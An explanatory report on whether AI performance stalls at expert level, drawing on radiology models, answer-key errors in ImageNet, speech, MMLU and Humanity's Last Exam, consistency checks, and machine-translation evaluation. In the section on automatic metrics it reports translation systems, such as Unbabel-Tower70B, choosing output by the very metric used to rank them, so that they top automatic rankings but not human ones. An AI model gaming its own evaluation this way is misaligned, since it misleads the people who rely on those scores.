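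The two versions use different cases, so their scores aren't comparable. Even so, scores rose from 30% to 57% in two months, and models reached near parity in accuracy the following year, so progress had not stalled. Developers have released stronger models since the 2.0 results. RadLE uses unusually hard cases, so its scores are weak evidence of how models do on ordinary ones.

General models struggle more when they have to find the abnormality themselves. *ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on operating the kind of viewing software radiologists use, scrolling through a scan and outlining the diseased area. The models used the tools correctly at least 89% of the time, but their outlines scored only 0% to 25%. When a simulated detector gave them the abnormality's location, scores on the same task rose to between 69% and 100%. The models lacked the ability to see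 the abnormality in the image, which is a real gap in skill.

Models built for radiology do better at that. One, DAMO RADAR, checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions in 18 organs and other structures. An abdominal CT examination can have hundreds of cross-sections, each made by combining many X-ray images. According to *RADAR*, the developers' own summary, the model learned from more than 400,000 examinations and radiologists' reports on them, without any labels made for the purpose. An earlier step divides each scan into organs and matches each organ with the sentences about it, so that a small lesion isn't lost among normal tissue.

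In a test on 300 patients, RADAR outperformed 23 of 26 radiologists on average, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The three who did slightly better were all among the 11 senior radiologists. One would expect this result if learning from many people's reports had removed their individual mistakes but not their shared ones. With RADAR's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%.

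### Learning from outcomes instead of opinions

Several AI systems that learn from something other than specialists' opinions find things in the images that specialists do not, as we would expect if those opinions are part of what holds AI back.

In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a network on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported. Doctors normally grade such X-rays for arthritis on a standard scale, but Black patients in the United States tend to have more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The standard grades accounted for only 9% of the difference in pain between the groups, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the scale leaves out, so causes outside the knee may explain less of the difference than the grades suggest. Training a network to match doctors' grades would not have rewarded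 it for detecting those signs.

In 2019, Attia and colleagues similarly trained a network on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The labels came from ultrasound scans, which show how strongly the heart pumps. The network learned to detect a weak heart from the ECG alone, which cardiologists normally cannot do, with an AUC of 0.93. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues had shown that a network can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors had known of no visible difference to look for.

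These results show that medical images can hold far more information than specialists extract, so a stall at expert level is hard to explain by a lack of further information in the images. The results don't show AI overtaking experts at their own work, because no specialist was trying to do these tasks.

Radiologists rarely look for tumours of the pancreas, stomach or bowel on CT scans taken without contrast dye, because the tumours are barely visible. DAMO Academy trained models on such scans from patients with and without each cancer. 新智元 reports that PANDA, the pancreatic model, found 31 lesions that doctors had missed among 20,530 people. The stomach model, GRAPE, was trained on scans from 3,470 patients with cancer and 3,250 without it. It beat radiologists in a reading test, with 21.8% higher sensitivity and 14.0% higher specificity.

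A third model, COCA, detects bowel cancer on scans without contrast. AJMC (2026) notes that doctors had long considered such scans unsuitable for this. COCA found five missed cases among 27,433 people. This is a small number, but some patients would otherwise go unexamined. A surgeon quoted in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, says fewer than 30% of patients in China agree to an endoscopy when doctors recommend one.

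Other models learn from what happened to patients years later. *Pillar-0* (2025) uses a chest scan to rank patients by their risk of developing lung cancer, and does so more accurately than Sybil, the best earlier model. Merlin learned from abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports, and the diagnosis codes in patients' records. According to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026), Merlin can predict the onset of disease years in advance and outperformed models built for single tasks.

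### Skill, labels, narrow tasks or slow adoption?

The answer differs by period and by task. Early computer-aided detection (CAD) was not accurate enough, and better methods solved that. In screening mammography, AI had passed the typical single reader by about 2020 and matched two readers a few years later, so its skill has not stalled at expert level, although its use has lagged.

Kelly and colleagues met both administrative and technical obstacles. British rules require two human readers, and the national screening software could not automatically record an AI's decision. When the researchers ran the system alongside normal screening at 12 London sites in 2023, it initially flagged 11.3% of women for recall in one service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system ranked women by risk as well as before, but the researchers had set its recall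 threshold using images from 2016. After an adjustment, its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A hospital that installs such a system has to keep checking it. In simulations, replacing the second reader with AI cut total reading time by about a third but required 60% more third opinions.

Hinton's forecast failed mostly because AI programs handled only narrow tasks. A program that outperforms radiologists on mammograms can't replace a radiologist who also reads abdominal scans, compares them with older ones and advises surgeons. AI was below expert level on this broader work until recently, and general models still are when they have to find the abnormality themselves. But the gap has been shrinking quickly since 2025, which suggests that AI has not reached a limit.

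The evidence on labels is suggestive but weaker. RADAR learned from radiologists' reports and performed about as well as the better radiologists, whereas PANDA and GRAPE learned from confirmed cancers and found tumours that radiologists can hardly see. Transpara's update improved only on cancers that radiologists had already caught. But PANDA and GRAPE each cover one disease and RADAR covers 146, so the difference may be due to breadth. In the two groups with tissue samples to check against, RADAR's AUC for four common cancers was between 0.891 and 0.984, so learning from radiologists' reports did not prevent good results against the ground truth. Researchers could test the effect of labels by training the same model twice on the same scans, once on the radiologists' reports and once on the patients' later diagnoses, and comparing how many of the cancers that radiologists missed each version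 finds.

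## Can a test show that a machine is better than the experts who set it?

A test can show this if its answer key is more accurate than the experts who take it. The science test GPQA Diamond is an example, because the people who wrote its questions could choose topics they knew well, so their answers are better than those of a colleague who has to work out the answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, lists scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even the strongest group of specialists in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection scored well below the model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its main index because the best models had saturated it.

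Scores become hard to interpret when a system is about as accurate as the answer key. The system loses points for being right where the key is wrong, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these cases from real mistakes.

### How a faulty answer key distorts scores

Suppose a system answers a share a of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the answer key is wrong on a share e of them. If the system's errors are independent of the key's, it earns a point in two cases: when both are right, and when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. Therefore:

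measured score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If e is 5%, a system that is right 98% of the time scores (0.98 × 0.95) + (0.02 × 0.05) = 93.2%, and an expert who is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%. The system still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.7 and becomes harder to detect. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, establishing the difference takes roughly 300 questions with a perfect key and roughly 800 with this one.

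A perfect system would score only 95%. If the questions have many possible answers, the second term is close to zero, because a system that is wrong rarely gives the same wrong answer as the key. The score is then about a(1 − e).

Experts often have the same training as the people who wrote the test, so they may make the same mistakes. Let s be the share of questions on which the expert and the key are both wrong. They agree when neither is wrong, which happens on a share a − e + s of the questions, and when both are, which adds another s:

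expert's score = a − e + 2s

| Share of the expert's mistakes that are also in the key | Expert (95% right) | System (98% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as expected by chance | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| 32% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 93.2% |

If the answer key contains more than about a third of the expert's mistakes, the expert outscores a system that makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

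A machine can benefit in the same way if its training labels contain the key's mistakes. A score above 1 − e, where e is the key's error rate, is a warning sign. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a system that scores 97% must be repeating some of the key's errors.

### Pictures

The best-known human score in picture recognition comes from one person. For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), two people sorted photographs into the contest's 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student, practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% of those wrong. The second person practised on only 100 and got 12.0% of 258 wrong. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest, got 6.8% of Karpathy's 1,500 pictures wrong.

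Karpathy was not an expert on most of what the pictures showed. About 37% of his errors involved telling apart similar species or breeds (the collection has more than 120 kinds of dog), and 24% came from overlooking that a category existed. GoogLeNet had more trouble than he did with small objects and filtered photographs. On 204 pictures both people labelled, at least one of them was right 97.6% of the time. A team of people would therefore probably have set a higher standard, although this count gives the pair ten guesses.

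In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94% for a Microsoft network, the first published result below Karpathy's 5.1%. But his rate was measured on only 1,500 pictures and has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so a lead of 0.16 points is too small to show that the network was better. A deeper Microsoft network won that year's contest with 3.57%, which is clearly lower than Karpathy's rate. The Microsoft team warned that the February result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general.

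The labels were a bigger problem than the sample size. ImageNet's makers collected pictures through web searches and asked people to confirm that each one matched the search term. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reported that when annotators could consider other labels, they picked another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the pictures.

Russakovsky and colleagues had judged only 0.3% of the labels wrong. They looked for faulty labels only among the pictures that Karpathy or GoogLeNet had missed, so they would not have noticed a wrong label that both had matched. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled another part of the collection, the 50,000 pictures that researchers usually test on, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the pictures had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed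 nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Some of the difference from 0.3% comes from stricter definitions, because the team also revised what several categories mean.

Three earlier studies examined the machines' remaining errors. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels and used them to score the old labels as they would a model's answers. Some recent models scored higher than the old labels. This fits the finding that a system can average out scattered errors in the labels it learns from.

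Shankar and colleagues (2020) counted a prediction as correct if it matched any valid label, and tested five trained people under the same rule. Only the newest models matched the best of the five, so by this measure machines reached human level about five years later than the 2015 results suggested. The rule is lenient because it leaves out problematic pictures and accepts predictions that reviewers marked as unclear, as *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) explains.

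In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) then reviewed every remaining answer counted as a mistake for a few top models. Nearly half were correct, while about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. A score of 97% therefore understated the models' skill, but they still made errors that few people would.

Volkov and colleagues' figures also show how errors in an answer key can raise a model's score. The original label is wrong for 8.6% of the pictures that contain a valid object, so a model that never repeated a wrong label could match at most 91.4% of the original labels. The best model in the comparison, EVA-02, matches 91.3%, but the figures imply that it gave the wrong original label for at least a third of the 4,150 mislabelled pictures. Some of these matches may be ordinary confusions between similar categories, but EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's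 labels and may have learned their errors.

GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that relies much less on such labels, was far less accurate overall than EVA-02 (78% against 91%), but it classified more of the mislabelled pictures correctly (44% against 34%). Correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by 0.05. It also changed the ranking of some closely matched models. SigLIP2-g had trailed EffNetV2 by 0.3 points on the old labels but led by 0.8 on the new ones.

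### Recorded telephone calls

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. People write the reference, so a human transcriber's error rate partly measures how often two careful listeners disagree.

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues claimed that Microsoft's system had matched professional transcribers on two sets of recorded calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk freely. IBM's researchers doubted the error rates reported for the human transcribers and measured their own for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017).

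| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribers, as measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Transcribers, as measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM based its human standard on the best of several transcribers, after a quality check, so it was closer to the top of the human range. By that standard, neither system had reached parity on Switchboard, and IBM's researchers called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". They pointed out that nearly all the training recordings resembled Switchboard, which left the systems unprepared for the family conversations in CallHome. Microsoft reported 5.1% on Switchboard later in 2017, equal to IBM's human figure, but that result did not show parity on CallHome.

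The reference transcripts also contained errors. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) reports that the best research system's error rate fell to 2.3% after researchers corrected the transcripts and changed the official scoring rules. More than half of the system's apparent errors had come from the test, so the test was not accurate enough to separate scores as close as 5.1% and 5.9%.

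In 2005, the best transcription systems had error rates of 20% to 30%. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that today's best system has an error rate of around 2% on read speech and between 5% and 12% on spontaneous speech, depending on the test set.

*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts* (2026) compares machine and human transcription of American religious radio. Automatic transcripts differed from human ones by 5.14%, while two people who transcribed the same clips differed by 2.57%. The machine's error rate is probably more than twice a person's, because the difference between two transcripts is roughly the sum of their error rates when errors are few and independent. If the two people were equally accurate, each had an error rate of about 1.3%. Subtracting that from 5.14% leaves about 3.9% for the machine, three times the human rate.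 People may make some of the same errors, which would lower the ratio, and other systems may do better than this one.

Average scores also hide large differences under difficult conditions. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) found that Zoom Scribe had an error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3% when one speaker dictated in a quiet room. When the same speaker whispered, the rates rose to 34.7% and 8.8%. Recordings of 107 other people confirmed that some systems drop many whispered words and others hardly any. The parity claims of 2016 and 2017 were about one kind of telephone call, and an equal score on those calls was weak evidence about speech in general.

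### Examinations with wrong answers

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers long used to compare language models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the exam's questions contain an error, based on a sample that reviewers checked by hand and traced to original sources where they could. Some of the faulty questions are merely unclear, so a good model can still choose the answer marked correct. But *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models already score above 90%, and at that level a difference of two or three points may be due more to the faulty questions than to the models' abilities.

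The same article presents Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built to be harder. Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 specialists contributed its 2,500 questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, had experts check the text-only chemistry and biology questions and concluded that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers.

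Scale AI's own review of a similar group of questions put the share of faulty questions at 18%, or 25% if one expert's dissent was enough to count a question as faulty. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

Part of the reason is hasty checking. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The method of selection made this worse. To keep the exam hard, its makers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, and a model that answers correctly will always "fail" a question with a wrong official answer. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong answers and that the models can solve three-quarters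 of the sound ones. The filter then keeps all of the faulty questions but only a quarter of the sound ones, so the faulty share rises to:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25) = 17%

Any exam that selects questions because machines fail them will also collect questions whose official answers are wrong. If 16% of the official answers are wrong and most questions are open-ended, a perfect system would score about 84%.

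*HLE-Verified* (2026) corrects many of the exam's questions but leaves a set of disputed ones for other specialists to resolve. The exam's makers also released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported HLE-Diamond scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. The best score on its results page for the original *Humanity's Last Exam* is 55.5%, by the older Claude Fable 5. Both the models and the questions changed, so comparing the top scores doesn't show how much the faulty answers had lowered them.

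Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% on its knowledge questions. The models may not know these obscure facts, or the official answers may still contain errors. Only another audit could distinguish between these explanations. The exam also has no obvious human score to beat, since it covers more than 100 subjects and nobody is an expert in all of them.

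### Measuring performance above expert level

Head-to-head contests need no answer key, and in chess and Go, ratings kept rising after programs had passed every human. Outside games, someone usually has to judge who did better. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes AA-Briefcase, a test in which models carry out office projects and earn Elo ratings from comparisons between pairs of results. These ratings rank the models against each other but do not show whether any of them is better than a professional. They are also only as reliable as the judge, a limit that also applies when humans judge translations. A single rating can also mislead when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as sometimes happens among StarCraft programs.

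Outcomes are better evidence, because they can prove the experts wrong. But the later diagnoses used to check mammograms took years, and they still depended partly on what doctors did. If the AI flags a small tumour and nobody examines the woman, the flag counts as a false alarm unless the tumour is found during the follow-up period. A single outcome is also weak evidence about a forecast. An event given a 70% chance may not happen even if the forecast was sound, so a fair comparison takes many events. And many judgements, such as whether a court's sentence was fair, have no outcome to check them against.

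Consistency checks look for sets of answers that cannot all be right, so they need neither an answer key nor a known outcome. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not happening. The true probabilities must add up to 100%, so the two forecasts are off by at least 20 points in total, whatever the truth is. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports such contradictions in three areas. A chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and GPT-4's forecasts of a sports record went up and down over time, although a record can only improve. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the criminal record.

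Testers now use such checks routinely. AA-Symmetry, one of the tests that Artificial Analysis runs, asks the same question in several forms, for example with the options moved or the question negated. A model scores zero if its preferred option changes. Otherwise its score is 1 minus the range, across the different forms, of:

(p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here p is the probability the model gives to its preferred option, and K is the number of options. For a yes-or-no question, a model that is 90% sure with one wording and 80% sure with another gets values of 0.8 and 0.6, and so a score of 0.8.

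Testing for consistency can also reveal weaknesses that an average hides. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave models simple questions in groups of four close variants. One task was to count the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

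A consistency check can prove that a system makes mistakes, but it can't show that the system makes fewer than an expert does. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as they were when backgammon experts consistently slotted. A machine that fails the check may still be as good as the experts, since the retinopathy graders often contradicted their own earlier grades.

Finally, a panel can review the cases where a contestant and the key disagree. For the 98% system and the key with 5% errors, this works well if the panel is always right. The two disagree on 6.8% of questions. The panel finds that the key was wrong on 4.9% and the system on 1.9%, which raises the system's score to 98.1%. The extra 0.1% comes from questions that the system and the key both got wrong, which the panel didn't review.

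The expert needs a new score too. An expert who shares all of the key's mistakes never disagrees with it, so they would keep a score of 100% if the panel reviewed only the expert's disagreements. Scored against the corrected key, the same expert gets about 95%. A fair panel therefore reviews both the machine's and the expert's disagreements with the key, without knowing who gave which answer, and then rescores both.

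Real panels make mistakes, and the machine's answer may sway them. Volkov and colleagues report that when GPT-4o disagreed with trained ImageNet annotators about difficult pictures, the annotators accepted its answer in about half of the cases. They also warn that seeing a model's suggestions can nudge people towards them. A panel may also reject a correct answer if it can't follow the reasons for it. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" actually showed a sidewinder, which non-experts can barely distinguish from the horned viper. The team confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

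## Did machine translation stall at the level of professional translators?

Translations are harder to score than pictures or exam answers, because most sentences have more good translations than an answer key can list. Whether a machine has reached the level of professional translators therefore depends on who the judges are, what they see and how much time they take.

Microsoft claimed parity with professional translators in 2018, but its evidence soon turned out to be weak. Translation systems have kept improving since, and by 2025 at least one ranked above the professional translation in most language pairs of the field's main annual contest. But the systems still make mistakes that a good translator would avoid. Hurried raters overlook many mistakes, so systems of different quality can seem equally good.

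### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. The test sentences came from WMT, an annual conference that runs translation contests. Bilingual raters scored the machine's translations and human ones from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time. The researchers counted it as parity if the two sets of scores did not differ significantly, so a small or noisy test could make parity easier to reach by hiding a real difference.

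Two groups of researchers re-examined the claim that year. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare the machine's translations with human ones. The translators had no significant preference for the human version when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but they preferred it when they read whole articles. Some mistakes can't be seen in a single sentence. If a system translates a company's name in two different ways, for example, each sentence may look fine, but a reader of the whole article will think there are two companies.

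Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English, which was a problem because translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and so easier to translate. The human translations were better on sentences originally written in Chinese. Professional translators also saw a larger gap between human and machine than other bilingual raters did.

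Both groups showed that Microsoft's system equalled professionals only under conditions that hid its weaknesses. They did not show that the system was poor. WMT's recent contests avoid two of these conditions by using source texts that are not themselves translations and showing raters each passage in context.

### How people rate a translation

In the simplest method, direct assessment, a rater gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. This is quick, but raters may disagree about what a 70 means, and the score does not show what was wrong with the translation.

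In error span annotation (ESA), raters first mark each error in a translation as minor or major, then score the translation from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means the translation preserves none of the meaning, 33 means it preserves some, 66 means it preserves most, and 100 means it is perfect. Marking the errors first should make raters' scores more consistent.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is more detailed. Raters also sort the errors into types, of which even the core version has 36, and the final score is a weighted count:

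MQM score = 5 × major errors + minor errors

A translation with one major and two minor errors gets 7, and lower scores are better.

WMT averages the scores over many segments, usually paragraphs or social media posts. It then sorts the systems into clusters according to which differences are statistically significant. WMT also ranks a human translation alongside the machines. If it is in the winning cluster, no system was significantly better.

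### The human version in the annual contests

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human translation was in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs, including English into Czech, German, Spanish, Icelandic, Japanese and Russian. It was in the second cluster for Chinese and the third for Hindi and Ukrainian. The most successful system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won in nine pairs.

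The Hindi result is weak evidence about professional translators in general. Before the contest, the organisers had an AI model check the human translations for errors, and the Hindi ones did worst. The agency that supplied them insisted they were flawless. The Russian translations did second worst, and their agency improved them. Each human translation came from whichever agency a sponsor paid, so it can be much worse than what the best translators could produce.

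*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human version was in the winning cluster for only 6 of 15 pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14. The two contests used different texts, languages and translators, so the fall from 64% to 40% does not measure progress exactly. However, two of the changes should have favoured the human version. The organisers used a model to select many texts that machines were likely to translate badly, and they added languages with little training data, such as Maasai and Bhojpuri.

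The best systems therefore seem to have passed expert level on this kind of text in most of the language pairs. This would be surprising if machine translation had stalled at the level of the people whose translations the systems learned from.

The size of the lead is uncertain because it depends on how many translations raters see at once. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rescored part of the 2025 contest's English-to-Japanese task, with one human version and nine from translation systems. The human version came fifth, 4.9 points behind the best system, when raters saw one translation at a time, and third, 1.4 points behind, when they saw four side by side. Seeing several versions may help raters recognise that an unusual wording is deliberate. But the test had only 97 segments, and two professionals who scored the same translation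 differed by 17 to 20 points on average, so a change of one or two places means little.

For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) adopted this side-by-side method, encouraged translators to start from machine output and correct it (post-editing), and left many language pairs without any human version. According to WMT's instructions for a related contest in automatic scoring, any reference translations will be machine output that people have edited or that software has selected and checked.

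*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reported a ranking by an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, in October 2026, before the human ratings were out. Post-edited human versions had an average rank of 1.3 across six language pairs. Human versions written from scratch averaged 13.3 across the seven pairs that still had them. Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese had both kinds, and in each pair the post-edited version ranked first and the from-scratch version ranked fifteenth.

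Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. Post-edited text may be more polished, or the AI judge may mark translations down too much for departing from the structure of the source, which people do more often when they translate from scratch. Only human ratings can settle this. If post-editing becomes the norm, machines will be compared with people who use machines, and we will learn less about how machines compare with unaided translators.

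### What slower judges found

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the contest's results depend on its raters. It used 497 English-to-Russian segments from the 2024 contest, each with the human translation and one from each of the seven top-rated systems. The contest's raters for this language pair were bilingual workers who had performed well on a crowdsourcing platform.

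The researchers recruited two new groups of raters. The first group were native Russian speakers with advanced English, who used the contest's ESA method. The second were 13 professional linguists, selected through translation tests and interviews, who used a new method called RATE. In RATE, raters grade the severity of each error from 1 to 5 and give separate scores for accuracy (whether the translation preserves the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads naturally).

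| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Clusters of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| Native speakers, same method | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional linguists, RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The last column counts the clusters based on scores from 0 to 100. Seven of the eight versions tied in the contest's ratings. The linguists' ratings separated nearly all the versions, and their weighted error counts separated all eight.

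Missed errors make it much harder to tell two translation systems apart. Suppose raters notice a random seventh of the errors, which is about how many the contest raters found compared with the linguists. The average difference between two systems then also shrinks to a seventh, but the random variation shrinks only to about 1/√7, or 38%. Telling the systems apart therefore takes about seven times as many segments. The problem could be worse if raters mostly miss subtle errors, because two systems that differ only in those errors would look the same however many segments people rated. A faulty answer key has a similar effect, since it also makes scores bunch together.

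Using the same method as the contest raters, the native speakers found five times as many errors, so the new method cannot explain most of the difference. Their skill and the extra time could explain it, but the study doesn't separate the two. It also can't establish that every additional error was real, because translation quality has no ground truth and some of what a careful linguist marks may be a matter of taste.

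The linguists appear to have found 90% of the errors that the contest raters marked, but that figure is inflated because Popov and colleagues counted every segment in which the contest raters marked nothing as full agreement. There must have been many such segments. The contest raters found only 21% of the errors that the linguists marked, which is a more informative comparison.

The separate scores for accuracy and fluency also show where the human version was ahead:

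| Version | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 78.8 |
| Human | 80.8 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 |

Two systems preserved the meaning better than the human translator, but no system was as fluent, so which version was best overall depended on how the researchers calculated the score. The human version came first by only 0.07 points when they averaged accuracy and fluency. It came third by the weighted error count, which favors accuracy because most major errors are errors of meaning. When they added up the severity of all errors, it was statistically tied with Dubformer and Claude.

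These results cover one human translation into one language, and the organisers' automatic check had rated that translation among the weakest. A better translator might have led on accuracy too. Five of the six researchers work at Yandex, whose system was among the eight, although it came fifth on the average of accuracy and fluency.

Still, the study is strong evidence for the evaluation-limit explanation. Anyone who looked only at the contest's scores would have concluded that the top systems had all reached the same level, at or near the human translator's. More careful raters found clear differences between the same translations.

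### Can software do the judging?

Careful rating is slow. At the linguists' median pace, rating all 3,976 translations takes more than 400 hours. Researchers therefore often use automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, many of them trained on past human ratings.

In 2025, Lorenzo Proietti, Stefano Perrella and Roberto Navigli asked whether such metrics had themselves reached human parity. They took one set of human ratings as the standard and measured how well other human raters and the metrics agreed with it. The best metrics often did as well as the other human raters or better, but the researchers advised caution about calling this parity.

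The study by Popov and colleagues gives one reason for caution, because it shows that some human raters are easy to match. They tested two automatic error detectors, which found 33% and 44% of the errors that the linguists had marked. Both beat the hurried contest raters, who found 21%, but they missed most of the errors and fell short of the native speakers, who found 52%. The measure does not count false alarms, so a detector can raise its figure by marking more text.

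Metrics also rank translations poorly when all of them are good. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used several metrics to rank eight translations of the same passage, drawn at random from the 2025 contest. They scored each metric by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs it put in the same order as the human raters minus the share it put in the opposite order. The best traditional metric scored 5.2% for Chinese and 8.6% for Russian. If there were no ties, it would have ordered only about 53 or 54 pairs in 100 correctly, compared with 50 for guessing.

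AI models that compared two translations at a time did better, scoring up to 23.1% for Chinese and 30.8% for Russian. Even these figures are low, but some of the disagreement must come from the human scores. If the contest's raters for these languages missed as many errors as the raters Popov and colleagues checked, a perfect judge would often disagree with them too. To find out how good the AI judges are, researchers would have to compare them with slower, more expert raters on the same passages.

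A metric that agrees with people on average can also stop doing so once developers optimise for it. Some systems generate many candidate translations and choose the one that a metric scores highest, which tends to select translations that the metric scores too highly. In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B came first in every language pair in the automatic ranking but not in the human one. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this was because it chose its output using one of the automatic ranking's own metrics. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking in all but one pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower.

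### Sentences chosen to make machines fail

The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) asked people to submit short texts that leading systems mistranslate, along with a correct translation and one or more rules for what to check. One item is an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and three leading systems all chose the female one, which the item's rule forbids. An AI model checks each translation, which passes only if it satisfies every rule for its item.

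The first version, with submissions up to September 2026, has 3,456 items in 109 languages. An item was accepted only if all but two of up to ten systems failed on it and the contributor's own translation passed. A second contributor who knew both languages then checked that the item was fair and the systems' mistakes were serious. For the main results, the researchers used 911 of the text-only items, again favouring the most difficult.

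The table compares pass rates on these items with scores from 22 bilingual raters. The raters judged a sample of 317 items from the collection, before and then after seeing the rules.

| Translation | Passed all rules | Raters' score without rules | Raters' score with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.8% | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 12.7% | 63.7 | 52.4 |
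| Google Translate | 1.6% | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The gap between 99.8% and 41.9% doesn't measure how much better people translate. Suppose a system mistranslates 5% of ordinary texts and a professional mistranslates 10%. If someone keeps only the texts that the system gets wrong and the professional gets right, the system will score 0% and the professional 100%, although the system is better overall. The benchmark's rules also favor the human translations, because the same person wrote both the rules and the human translation for each item. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues say that the benchmark isn't meant to estimate how well a system serves a typical user.

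The benchmark shows that the best systems still make mistakes a competent translator can avoid, and not only with rare languages or obscure words. It is also useful for comparing systems, especially those that contributors never saw while writing their items. One of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed only 19.4% of the items, so they are hard for more than just the systems they were chosen to defeat. Scores also vary widely between models, with no sign of clustering at a common limit. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 10.0%, while the newer and larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which contributors had been trying to defeat, passed 41.9%.

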